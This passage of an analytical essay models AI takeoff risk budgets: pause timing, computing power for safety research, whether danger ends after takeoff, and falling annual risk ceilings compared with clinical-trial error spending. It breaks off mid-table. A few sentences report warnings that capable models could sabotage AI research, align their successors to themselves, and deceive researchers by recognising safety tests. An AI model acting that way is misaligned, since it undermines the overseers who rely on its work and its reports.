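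The value of a pause also depends on how the company uses its computing power. Gan assumes that the company learns 2.16 times as fast if it moves the computing power freed from capability research into safety research. A month's pause at the start is then worth 0.255, and pausing is worthwhile until month 16.7. If the company instead uses all its computing power to serve customers, Gan assumes it learns at half the usual rate, from watching its models in use, and pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8. The AI Futures Project suggests this customer-only pause as a stopgap because it is easy to enforce, but it gives up much of the learning that makes waiting worthwhile.

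The overall level of danger doesn't change the best date in this model. Someone who thinks a full-speed takeoff carries only a 5 percent risk would scale down both A and w, so waiting would still be worthwhile until the same month. But it would reduce cumulative hazard by much less, about 0.004 for a month at the start. Counting ordinary deaths as Bostrom does would add about 0.002 to the harm from each month of waiting, which hardly matters early on in the 75 percent scenario but would cancel about half of the reduction in the 5 percent one.

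### When to begin a year-long pause

A regulator is more likely to order one long pause than to choose month by month. Gan therefore compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability research budget into safety. This raises safety research's share of computing power eleven-fold, from 5 to 55 percent, but safety learning becomes only 2.16 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half grows with the square root of the amount used.

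If the pause begins immediately, a year of this research cuts later hazard by 89 percent, from 1.386 to 0.149. The pause itself adds 0.011, bringing the total to 0.160. This corresponds to a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Starting the pause later does not reduce the risk further if research productivity stays constant and knowledge keeps its value.

Even this would use about three times a 5 percent risk budget. By the model's formulas, the company would have to pause for about 19 months at the start to keep the whole takeoff within budget, or almost four years if safety research stayed at its usual share. Both pauses are longer than the US lead of about a year.

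Gan then relaxes the two assumptions that favour an early start. In one variation, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, because researchers can study and use stronger models. In another, half of the safety knowledge gained at the start loses its value by the end, because methods developed on weak models don't fully work on strong ones. In every case, proceeding at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

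| Research productivity by the end | Early knowledge that survives | Best month to start | Probability if the pause starts at once | Probability if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

A year-long pause benefits substantially from starting later only when both changes apply. By month 9.2, about 6 percent of the full-speed hazard has passed, and safety research is only about 22 percent more productive than at the start, because capability rises slowly for most of the takeoff. Capability also has less left to grow after the later pause, so about 14 percent more of the knowledge lasts to the end. Together, these effects leave about 39 percent more useful knowledge at the end of the takeoff than pausing at the start would.

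Whether 39 percent more knowledge justifies the wait depends on how much hazard an immediate pause would leave. If all the knowledge lasts, an immediate pause removes 89 percent of later hazard, so more knowledge can add little. If half the knowledge fades, an immediate pause removes only about two thirds of the hazard at the end, so better research can help more.

Losing knowledge raises the probability of catastrophe far more than choosing a bad start date does. The loss raises it from 15 to about 30 percent, and choosing the best start date lowers that by at most 3 points. The date matters somewhat more in a slower takeoff. In a 36-month takeoff where productivity triples and half of early knowledge fades, the best start is month 26, and waiting until then lowers the probability by a further 6 points.

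### The case for saving time until late

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, argues that slowing down matters most late in the takeoff, when going too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research and governance. It therefore criticises rules that limit capability research to a constant share of computing power, because they add most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak. It would prefer regulators to let companies advance while the evidence of safety is strong, so that more time remains to work with capable systems. Bostrom's advice to hurry to AGI and then pause relies on a similar expectation that extra time is more useful once systems are capable.

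The two views differ mainly in whether they assume that, as models improve, safety research becomes much more productive and earlier work loses value. In Gan's baseline, research productivity is constant and knowledge is permanent, so it is better to learn first. The AI Futures Project expects capable AI to do much of the useful work, so it would keep time in reserve for that stage.

Its argument is stronger for short pauses than for the year-long one in the table. If productivity triples and all knowledge lasts, Gan's formulas imply that a one-month pause with extra safety research reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.23 if taken at the start and 0.26 if taken at month 12. One month of research leaves most of the later hazard in place, so it is worth waiting until the research is better. At month 16, the same pause would reduce hazard by only about 0.20, because the risk during the pause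 itself would be so high by then. Under these assumptions, a government that could pause for only one month should therefore do so fairly late, but not at the very end.

In Gan's model, the hazard of each step doesn't depend on speed, so slowing down late helps only by allowing time for research. If haste adds danger, as the AI Futures Project suggests, his formula understates the value of slowing down late.

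The risk of sabotage by AI models could also keep safety research from speeding up as much as capability. The AI Futures Project warns that sufficiently capable models could sabotage AI research and align their successors to themselves. It proposes barring companies from using models less than about nine months old for AI research, partly to postpone that danger. A model's help is less useful if researchers have to check everything it does for sabotage. The late pause is most valuable if capable AI arrives before AI that can deceive the people studying it, or if researchers can detect such deception reliably.

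Gan also tested the rule against using recent models, which acts mostly late, with each of his ten versions of the safety technology. He adjusted the rule each time to cause a year of delay. It raised the probability of catastrophe in three versions, once only slightly, and lowered it in seven, by up to 36 percentage points. Limits on computing shares, the kind of rule that the AI Futures Project criticises for slowing development too early, did better in all ten. But those limits also require much more safety research, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

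Keeping time in reserve also has political risks. The AI Futures Project points out that a government that plans to slow down later might change its mind, or might recognise the milestone it was waiting for only after companies have passed more dangerous ones. Slowing down earlier would set a precedent and teach officials how to do it.

Delaying early could use up some of the American lead, which would leave less time to pause later. But the AI Futures Project thinks the lead could survive if American companies currently have poor security and are improving it. At full speed, the companies might build very capable models that China could steal almost immediately, whereas slower development would give them time to protect the models first.

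In practice, the two positions are closer than their arguments about timing suggest. Both involve slowing development from the start of the takeoff, but they differ over how much of the available delay to save for the end. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin roughly when AI fully automates software engineering, which is month 0 in Gan's scenario. Its members disagree about whether to begin earlier.

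### Early safety work without a pause

Safety knowledge can also grow before the dangerous steps without delaying capability, if safety research uses computing power that would otherwise serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares this with taking the computing power from capability research, using the same takeoff scenario and a limit on how much service customers lose. At the baseline limit, customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

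With a constant allocation, that is enough to raise safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent of computing power. The customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, and capability research stays at 50 percent. Every new capability still arrives on its original date, so the policy adds no months of state hazard and uses none of the lead over rivals. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

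Doing more of the safety work early lowers it further, to 51.0 percent, for the same loss of services. Timing accounts for 6.7 of the 24 points, a little over a quarter of the gain. The remaining 17.3 points come from doing more safety research at all. In the best allocation Gan found, safety research begins with more than a third of all computing power and falls back to 5 percent by the halfway point of the capability index, at about month 15. (He calls this front-loading safety, which is a different thing from front-loading risk.)

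Regulators could get most of this benefit from a much simpler rule that gives safety research 25.8 percent of computing power for roughly the first year and 5 percent after that. The probability would then be 52.1 percent, and an agency would have to check only one change in the allocation.

Here, early safety work protects against more of the hazard still to come, and customers lose less by giving up computing power early, when there is less of it and the models are weaker. Because of this smaller loss, safety research would have to become more than 3.2 times as productive during the takeoff before shifting it later relative to customer use could be worthwhile, so the tripling in the earlier table wouldn't be enough. The 3.2 threshold depends on how the model values services and on the assumption that a given share of computing power produces no more safety knowledge when total computing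 power grows.

If full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. A constant allocation would leave about 16 percent if it cut cumulative hazard by the same proportion as in the 75 percent case, so timing lowers the risk by only two or three more points. Both results exceed a 5 percent budget. In Gan's lower-risk runs, a full-speed risk of 10 percent falls to 5.3 percent, and one of 5 percent falls to 2.6 percent. At those lower estimates, early safety work alone could nearly or fully meet the budget, without a pause.

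Taking the computing power from capability research instead removes 25 percent more hazard for each unit moved, because slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up. It also postpones better models, with each percentage point taken from capability research delaying the end of the takeoff by about 0.11 months. At the baseline limit, this option adds less than one point to the best customer-funded result. But at a limit six times as large, early cuts to capability research lower the probability from 30 percent to 21 percent if the computing power released at the end of the takeoff can serve customers immediately, and to 14.5 percent if it can't.

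In the model, once capability research uses more than about 64 percent of a company's computing power, customers lose less if the computing power for extra safety work comes from that research. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, which indicate that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. He concludes that such a company should make room for extra safety work by slowing capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research alone could still be below 64 percent.

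### Measuring the benefit of safety research

All these results depend on how much safety research reduces the hazard, which Gan says nobody has measured. Measuring it would require credible estimates of a model's hazard before and after a particular piece of safety work, because counts of papers and improvements on safety tests don't show how much the chance of catastrophe has fallen. The AI Futures Project notes that the Frontier Risk Report by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, gives no numerical estimates of risk, although METR had access to information inside the companies.

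Researchers would also have to test whether a method that works on one generation of models still works on the next. Gan's 50 percent loss illustrates partial failure, but he offers no evidence for that rate or for the baseline assumption that nothing is lost. Better procedures for restricting a model's access to computers seem more likely to last than a test for deception, which could fail once a model learns to recognise the test. An average rate of loss would not show whether the methods that fail are the ones needed for the most dangerous models.

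Regulation can affect how useful safety research is. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish the code and results of mandatory safety research, because auditors would struggle to tell it apart from capability research. But a company that wants to keep its best algorithms secret might run the experiments on less realistic systems, and the findings might then not apply to the models that matter. To limit this problem, the project would first require companies to devote about 5 percent of their computing power to the research and would let them keep some of it secret with approval. It would raise the requirement to about 25 percent only once the research was producing safety progress without much capability progress.

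A pause is less complete when safety research also improves capability. If a fifth of the computing power spent on safety also advances capability, Gan finds that a year-long pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 49 points instead of 55. The overlap also makes it harder to choose an allocation in advance. Without overlap, a constant split of computing power chosen before anyone knows how productive safety research is comes within 0.3 points of the best constant split in the ten technologies Gan tested. The gap can reach 5.9 points with overlap at the baseline limit, when the released computing power can serve customers immediately. A split close to the best one may still leave substantial risk.

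Justifying an early pause takes much weaker evidence than justifying a late one. At the start of the scenario, v is positive if a month of safety research removes more than 0.17 percent of later hazard, about a fiftieth of the rate Gan assumes. At month 15, it has to remove almost 5 percent, more than half of the assumed rate. But if safety research is a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, a year-long pause at the start with extra safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to about 68 percent, and it uses up the entire US lead.

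## Will the dangerous period end?

The calculations so far include only the risk from the takeoff period. A large early allowance makes most sense on that assumption, because taking the risk gets society to safety and no further danger follows. If danger continues, a society that has used most of its budget to get through the takeoff has little left for the years afterwards.

Suppose a regulator with a 5 percent risk budget over 20 years uses half of the allowed cumulative hazard during an 18-month takeoff. The other half has to last the remaining 222 months, which leaves about 0.012 percent a month. If the hazard after the takeoff were 0.1 percent a month, a tenth of the limit in the AI Futures Project's example, the total risk over the 20 years would be about 22 percent.

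### The time-of-perils hypothesis

The idea that humanity is passing through a temporary danger is older than the current debate about AI. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined intelligent species on many planets discovering that science can both save lives and take them on a vast scale. Some species would limit what may be done and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others would perish. The time-of-perils hypothesis, named after this passage, holds that catastrophic risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives.

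In 1984, as *High risk, low reward* recounts, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of people with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. He later called the present "the hinge of history" and suggested that humanity would get through its most dangerous period if it acted wisely over the next few centuries.

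In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) over the coming century. He puts the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at no more than about one in 10,000 per century.

Ord argues that humanity can't sustain the present level of risk, and his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. At a risk of one in six per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 16 percent. At half that risk, the chance is 42 percent for ten centuries but about 1 percent for fifty, so a lower constant risk only postpones the catastrophe. Ord concludes that the dangerous period is unlikely to last more than a few centuries, because humanity will either reduce the risk or destroy itself.

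This shows that the period will end, but not that it will end safely. Ord calls a safe ending existential security, and it would require lowering each risk and then building institutions that keep it low for good. He sees no major obstacle to this if humanity makes it a priority, but a regulator would need a reason to expect that people will do it, not only that they could.

### How the later risk changes the expected future

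David Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts the hypothesis, measures what it changes with a model that Ord and Thomas Adamczewski developed. In its simplest form, the risk r is the same in every century. The expected number of further centuries is the sum of the chances of surviving each one:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) / r.

At 20 percent per century, this is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on, which adds up to 4. The 20 percent figure illustrates a pessimistic view and covers all existential risks, not only those from AI.

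Now suppose that the high risk lasts for N centuries and then drops to a lower level, s. The expected future becomes

[1 − (1 − r)^N] × (1 − r) / r + (1 − r)^N × (1 − s) / s.

The second term is the chance of surviving the dangerous period multiplied by the expected length of the safer future. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, with a 20 percent risk in each, the chance of surviving it is 64 percent. If risk then falls to 1 percent per century, humanity can expect about 65 more centuries. If risk falls to 0.01 percent, humanity can expect about 6,400. The table applies the formula to other cases, all with a risk of 20 percent per century during the dangerous period.

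| Length of the dangerous period | Expected centuries if risk falls to 1% | If it falls to 0.1% | If it falls to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 80 | 800 | 8,000 |
| 2 centuries | 65 | 641 | 6,400 |
| 5 centuries | 35 | 330 | 3,279 |
| 10 centuries | 14 | 111 | 1,077 |
| 20 centuries | 5 | 15 | 119 |

How a regulator divides the early risk between the two centuries hardly matters here. In the case with 65 expected centuries, if the overall chance of surviving the early period stays at 64 percent, the expected future is 64.6 centuries with all the early risk in the first century, 64.8 with an even division, and 65.0 with all of it in the second. Halving the early risk in both centuries would raise the figure to 82, and halving the later risk, from 1 to 0.5 percent, would raise it to 129. An early risk allowance therefore does much more good if it lowers the risk that remains afterwards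 than if it only shifts risk within the early period.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that people who think current risk is very high need the hypothesis that the dangerous period will end more than they realise. Without it, high risk makes reducing the present danger less valuable than it seems. In the constant-risk model, halving this century's risk is worth half the value of one century, whether the risk falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent. The larger cut is more likely to save humanity this century, but humanity then faces a 20 percent risk in every later century.

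More ambitious interventions don't help much if risk stays high. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, starting from 20 percent, is worth only five ninths of a century. Even cutting it permanently by 90 percent is worth just 45 centuries. Thorstad also considers what happens if later centuries are more valuable, for instance because more people are alive. If value grows with the square of time, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the present century at a risk of 20 percent, but 495 times at 2 percent.

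Thorstad therefore regards the time of perils as the most plausible way to defend the enormous value some philosophers place on preventing catastrophe. But for this to work, risk must fall a long way, since a drop from 20 to 1 percent yields 65 centuries, not thousands. A drop to 0.01 percent would bring risk from all sources down to about the level Ord estimates for natural causes alone.

The fall in risk must also come soon. If risk falls to the same 0.01 percent only after 20 dangerous centuries, humanity has about a 1 percent chance of reaching safety. Cutting the first century's risk by a tenth would then add only 3 expected centuries, compared with 160 if the danger lasted two centuries.

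Finally, the fall in risk must last. Suppose that two dangerous centuries give way to ten very safe ones, at 0.01 percent, and that risk then returns to 20 percent permanently. The expected future is about 10 centuries, compared with 6,400 if risk had stayed at 0.01 percent. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) also criticises calculations that ignore background risk, the danger from other sources. If AI risk fell to zero but other threats still carried a 5 percent risk per century, the expected future would be 19 centuries.

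Thorstad finds none of the explanations offered for such a fall convincing. Sagan and Ord both suggest that humanity could become wiser about its own power. But we can't infer from growing wisdom alone how far risk would fall, or when. Going from 20 to 0.01 percent would be a 2,000-fold reduction, and a single reckless group with a dangerous enough technology could undo everyone else's caution. Settling other planets might protect humanity from some disasters, but Thorstad thinks it would do little against bioterrorism or misaligned AI.

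These objections point to missing evidence but don't show that risk will stay high. Thorstad's first version called the hypothesis probably false. The later version, *High risk, low reward*, says it is not well supported, which is easier to defend. A constant 20 percent risk forever is also a strong assumption. The most developed reply concerns growing wealth, which Thorstad also doubted would make humanity safe.

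### Why a richer society might become safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, agree that supporters of the hypothesis have mostly asserted it without a strong defence, and they offer an economic one. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they give up more consumption for safety. This could reduce risk even if every new technology, on its own, makes the world more dangerous.

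In the model, A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume. A planner chooses x, the share of this that people actually consume, and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by banning risky production. The yearly hazard is

δ = c × A^α × x^β,

where c is a constant, α is how strongly technology raises hazard, and β is how strongly restraint lowers it. A second equation describes how much people value consumption. Its key parameter, γ, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1.5, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar only about 35 percent as much.

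While society is poor, giving up consumption hurts a lot and the future is worth comparatively little, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Eventually, society becomes rich enough that some sacrifice is worthwhile. From then on, the planner keeps increasing the sacrifice so that the benefit of consuming 1 percent more equals the damage from the added hazard.

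When γ is above 1, the benefit of 1 percent more consumption shrinks towards zero as people get richer. The value of civilisation levels off. For the two sides to stay equal, hazard has to keep falling towards zero, and in the long run it falls each year by

(β − α)(γ − 1) / (β + γ − 1) × g,

where g is the growth rate of technology. Because this fall is exponential, the hazards of all future years add up to a finite total and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar pattern that economists describe for pollution. Consumption still grows in the long run, but more slowly than technology does.

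In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example, technology grows by 2 percent a year, γ is 1.5, α is 1 and β is 2. Hazard is now about 0.1 percent a year. It rises for roughly another 25 years and then falls, in the long run by 0.4 percent a year. The chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent. Some of these values come from economic research or published estimates of risk, but they chose others partly to make the curve easy to see.

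### When faster technology reduces risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this model to argue that faster technological progress usually reduces total risk. They start with a simpler case without a planner, where hazard depends only on the level of technology. Total risk then depends on the time spent at each level, as with state hazard in Gan's model, and faster progress shortens that time.

If hazard eventually falls fast enough for cumulative hazard to be finite, speeding up lowers that total. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration can't make matters worse. A permanent halt is disastrous because it leaves society at a positive hazard for ever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Hazard might be lower for a while, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century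 again.

Adding the planner strengthens the argument. Progress makes society richer sooner, which brings forward strict safety policy, and the prospect of a better future makes people more careful even before they become rich. But the effect is small in the numerical example, where jumping ahead ten years today raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

The result depends on where the danger comes from. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a term for step hazard, which rises with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves how long it lasts, so total risk doesn't change. Step hazard works this way in Gan's model. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard for half as long, so total risk doubles. When danger comes only from advances, stopping completely is safest.

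A good planner can offset some of the danger of speed. Once society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk in the model as long as ζ is below 1 + β / (γ − 1), which is 5 with the values above. But this generous limit depends on the assumption that one safety measure protects against several dangerous experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases works like that because it can catch an outbreak from any laboratory, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the effect of speed on this kind of risk ambiguous, and they think that in other plausible models faster progress would probably not tend to lower it, even with good policy.

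Faster technological growth can also increase risk if safety doesn't keep pace. In one of the paper's examples, protection improves on a fixed timetable, and the hazard after t years is A / (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, total hazard over all time is finite and humanity may survive, but if A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. The example could apply to AI if laws, international agreements and safety methods take a fixed number of years to develop, however fast the models improve.

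The main result therefore applies when technology in general speeds up and policy is good. It doesn't cover speeding up AI while research on controlling it continues at the old pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their argument isn't a case against regulating dangerous technologies, because strict regulation is one of the main ways that growth reduces risk in their model.

### Does the model answer Thorstad?

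Thorstad criticised an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner, in which danger grew with consumption. That assumption may suit climate change, but Thorstad pointed out that the dangers people worry about most, such as AI and engineered diseases, grow with technology. In the newer model, technology raises the danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this version withstands the criticism.

It does answer that objection. It also explains why people who care mostly about their own lifetimes might eventually make the world very safe, since the result holds at any discount rate. But it shows only that growth could end the dangerous period under certain conditions, and two of those conditions are close to what Thorstad doubts.

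The model assumes that β is greater than α, which means society can always reduce hazard by keeping consumption constant and spending all its extra output on protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner need this assumption because catastrophe is otherwise unavoidable in their model unless consumption falls to zero. The assumption isn't obviously true of AI. Money can pay for more safety researchers and secure data centres, but it may not be enough if nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its developers.

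The planner is also an idealisation, a single authority that sees the hazard correctly and makes the best choice for everybody. AI companies that race each other, by contrast, gain from moving fast and bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reverse their conclusion if it were severe and lasting enough, and they cite an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that governments now do far less about existential risk than they should.

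Another weakness is that the hazard declines slowly. By the model's formulas, the hazard in the numerical example peaks at almost 0.18 percent a year and then takes more than six centuries to fall to 0.01 percent a year, or about 1 percent per century. That is slower than the two-century passage in Thorstad's example and far too slow to help within a 20-year AI budget. The decline would be quicker if technology grew faster. With growth of 20 percent a year instead of 2, the hazard would eventually halve about every 17 years instead of every 170, but it would also rise faster before the peak.

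### What changes if danger continues after the takeoff

In the baseline of Gan's takeoff model, hazard reaches 1.20 a month at the end of the takeoff and then drops immediately to zero, which is a much stronger assumption than a gradual decline.

Gan also tests two versions in which danger continues. In one, a quarter of the hazard comes after the takeoff. In the other, the state hazard of the final model continues at full level, then declines as safety research adds knowledge. In both, the total chance of catastrophe at full speed is still 75 percent. The table shows how many percentage points each policy cuts from that chance when Gan adjusts the policy to use a year of the lead.

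| Policy | Danger ends with the takeoff | A quarter of hazard comes later | The final model's state hazard continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum computing shares for safety research and customers | 59 | 60 | 64 |
| Year-long pause with extra safety research | 55 | 54 | 56 |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 11 | 20 | 52 |
| Only older models may do AI research | 7 | 12 | 30 |

The two policies at the top have most of their effect early, and their usefulness is about the same in every version. The other two slow development mainly towards the end and become much more useful when danger continues. Safety knowledge gained just before the end of the takeoff helps little if the danger is about to disappear, but it protects all the later years if the danger remains. This supports the AI Futures Project's case for saving some delay until late.

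Keeping the total at 75 percent hides how much the assumption affects the level of risk. By the model's formulas, about 83 percent of the cumulative hazard in the last column comes after the takeoff, so the takeoff carries only a 21 percent chance of catastrophe. Someone who believes that the takeoff alone carries a 75 percent chance, as in the AI Futures Project's example, would have to add the later risk to that.

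If the danger continues after the takeoff, catastrophe is almost certain at full speed. The final model's state hazard is about 0.6 a month when the takeoff ends. If safety research then reduces it by 8.3 percent a month, the usual rate in the model, the remaining danger adds 6.95 to the cumulative hazard of 1.386. A year-long pause at the start with extra safety research would leave about a 60 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 15 percent if danger ends with the takeoff.

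The total risk then depends heavily on how quickly safety improves once very capable AI exists. If research became ten times as productive after the takeoff, the total with the same pause would be about 21 percent instead of 60. If research stopped reducing the hazard, the danger would never end and the total would approach 100 percent. None of these rates has been measured, and Gan's scenario assumes the most favourable case.

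### Would advanced AI end the danger?

The strongest reason to expect the dangerous period to end, and the one behind Gan's baseline, is that AI could do the safety research that people can't do fast enough. A system that outperforms the best human experts and remains under control could test its successor more thoroughly than any human team could, and that successor could then test the next one. Each generation would start with more safety knowledge, so hazard might fall quickly even as capability kept rising.

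This argument works only if developers know that the first such system is trustworthy. Otherwise, the AI Futures Project warns, it could sabotage the research. Checking must also keep up with capability at every later step. A small chance of failure in each generation adds up unless that chance shrinks fast enough.

Advanced AI might also protect people from all other dangers, as Binder's model assumes. AI could plausibly help find software flaws, detect new diseases early and develop vaccines. It could also make society much richer, and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people want more safety as they get richer. But wanting more safety reduces risk only if governments act on it, and fast growth leaves them little time.

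Danger may well continue after the takeoff period, because reaching that capability milestone doesn't prevent further advances. Developers could keep building systems well beyond the level of top human experts, each with its own step hazard. Gan's capability index stops at 1 because the scenario ends there, so the model doesn't cover what happens beyond that point.

One company's success also doesn't make other companies' systems safe. A less careful developer, or another country, could reach the same level a year later with an unaligned system. The first company's AI might help defend against it, but that depends on whether defence is easier than attack at that level of capability. Even perfect alignment to an owner's goals wouldn't stop the owner from using a system to build weapons or seize power.

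Faster science could also create new dangers. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which might destroy the civilisation that draws them. If AI speeds up research, there would be more inventions each year. More of the total risk would fall within a 20-year budget, even if the risk from each invention stayed the same.

Permanently preventing all of these dangers might require very strong control over who can build what. But Ord also counts a permanent, inescapable totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe, so an AI-enforced system that ended every other risk could itself become a catastrophe if the wrong people controlled it and nobody could remove them.

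Capable, trustworthy AI seems more likely to reduce the hazard than to remove it. A large reduction would still be very valuable, but a budget can't treat the remaining hazard as zero. The result of the investment test from earlier also depends on whether the danger ends. Suppose that AI carries a hazard of 0.01 a year for ten years, and a faster plan adds 0.02 early on but reaches the expected end of the dangerous period five years sooner. If the danger ends there, the plan avoids 0.05 and is worthwhile. If the hazard continues at 0.01 a year, arriving sooner avoids nothing, and the plan only adds 0.02.

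The case for taking early risk to build a lasting defence doesn't depend on the danger ending. If taking the same 0.02 risk produced protection that halved the yearly hazard, that protection would avoid 0.05 of risk over ten years and 0.10 over twenty. A regulator who is unsure whether the danger will end therefore has more reason to accept early risk for durable protection than for speed.

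## How should annual or monthly ceilings change over time?

A company can't plan next month's work around a 20-year total, so a regulator would have to divide a risk budget into monthly or annual ceilings. A simple way to tighten the ceilings is to cut them by a fixed fraction every year. They then add up to a finite total, even if the schedule never ends.

### Falling ceilings and their totals

If the ceiling in the first year is c and each later ceiling is smaller by a fraction q, the total over all years is

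c + c(1 − q) + c(1 − q)² + … = c / q.

The first-year ceiling is therefore q × H, where q is the yearly cut and H is the cumulative hazard that the budget allows. For a 5 percent budget, H is 0.0513, so a yearly cut of 20 percent gives a first-year ceiling of 0.2 × 0.0513, or about 1 percent. The table shows other cuts for the same budget.

| Yearly cut | Ceiling in year 1 | Ceiling in year 10 | Share of budget used in 5 years | Share used in 20 years |
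|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.26% | 0.16% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 0.51% | 0.20% | 41% | 88% |
| 20% | 1.03% | 0.14% | 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 0.005% | 97% | Almost 100% |

The faster the ceiling falls, the higher the first year's ceiling has to be to reach the same total. The slowest schedule in the table leaves over a third of the budget unused after 20 years, so a regulator who cares only about that period could set a higher starting ceiling.

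Ceilings can also fall every year and still add up to an unlimited total. Suppose the ceiling in year n is 1/n of the first year's, so it is half as high in year 2 and a third as high in year 3. Years 3 and 4 together allow more than half as much risk as year 1, and so do years 5 to 8 and years 9 to 16. Every doubling of the period adds at least half of year 1's ceiling to the total, so if companies use the full allowance, catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

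How soon this matters depends on the starting ceiling. If an annual ceiling starts at 1 percent and falls as 1/n, the chance of catastrophe is 3.5 percent after 20 years and passes 5 percent only in year 95. But suppose a monthly ceiling starts at 1.20, the hazard at the end of a full-speed takeoff in Gan's scenario. Even if it falls as 1/n, it would allow a 98 percent chance of catastrophe within a year.

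Ceilings that fall as 1/nᵖ have a finite total only if p is greater than 1. For 1/n², the total is 1.645 times the first ceiling, so a 5 percent budget would allow a first-year ceiling of about 3.1 percent. The same rule explains the earlier example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in which humanity could survive indefinitely only if protection improved fast enough relative to technology.

### The best division

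A finite total doesn't make a schedule a good one. Let B_t(h) be the benefit that society gets from accepting a hazard h in year t. If moving a little risk from year 3 to year 8 would gain more than it loses, the regulator should move it, and should keep doing so until no such move helps. At the best division, the last unit of risk buys the same benefit at every date:

B₁′(h₁) = B₂′(h₂) = B₃′(h₃) = …

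For example, suppose the benefit from a hazard of h in year t is b_t × √h, so each extra unit of risk in a year brings less benefit than the one before. The rule then makes each year's hazard proportional to b_t². If b_t falls by about 10.6 percent a year, the best ceilings fall by 20 percent a year, as in the schedule that starts at 1 percent. If b_t is constant, the ceilings should stay constant, and if it rises, they should rise too.

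Two things favour taking more of the risk early. New medicines help more of the people alive today if they arrive sooner, as Bostrom's calculations about life expectancy show. Taking risk early may also produce defences that lower later hazard. If one unit of early risk removes 0.4 units of later hazard, it uses only 0.6 units of the budget, so it is worthwhile if its direct benefit is at least 60 percent of a later unit's. If it removes more than one unit, it lowers total risk and passes the investment test.

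Other considerations favour saving risk for later. A catastrophe in year 2 would also destroy the benefits of years 3 to 20, which people would already have enjoyed if it happened in year 20. Later models may also be more useful, and a regulator will know more by then about which activities are dangerous.

Better safety methods can justify either raising or lowering risk ceilings over time. Suppose each unit of AI activity becomes 20 percent less dangerous every year. A regulator might want to lower the ceilings, since companies could do the same work with less risk. But the same risk would also allow more activity in later years, which is a reason to leave more of the risk budget for them. If the benefit grows with the square root of activity, the best ceilings rise by 25 percent a year. If extra activity soon adds little, so that the shortfall from the maximum benefit is inversely proportional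 to activity, the best ceilings fall by about 11 percent a year.

### How clinical trials divide an error allowance

Medical researchers already divide a total probability over time. In a drug trial, they accept a fixed chance, often 5 percent, of declaring that a drug works when it doesn't. If they check the results several times and stop as soon as the drug looks effective, they get several chances to make that mistake. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that repeated checks raise the chance of this mistake above the intended level unless the test allows for them.

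The usual solution is a spending function, which states how much of the allowance the researchers may have used by each point in the trial. *Sequential monitoring of response-adaptive randomized clinical trials* (2010) defines it as any increasing function α(t) that starts at 0 and reaches the full allowance α at the end, when t is 1. At each check, the researchers spend the difference between its present value and its value at the previous check. The paper gives three standard shapes:

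- O'Brien–Fleming type: α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(z / √t)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 1.96 for a 5 percent allowance
- Linear: α(t) = αt
- Pocock type: α(t) = α × ln[1 + (e − 1)t]

The table applies these formulas to a 5 percent allowance with four equally spaced checks. It includes a fourth shape, αt², which appears in *Sequential Design with Derived Win Statistics* (2024).

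| Spending function | Spent at check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 | Total |
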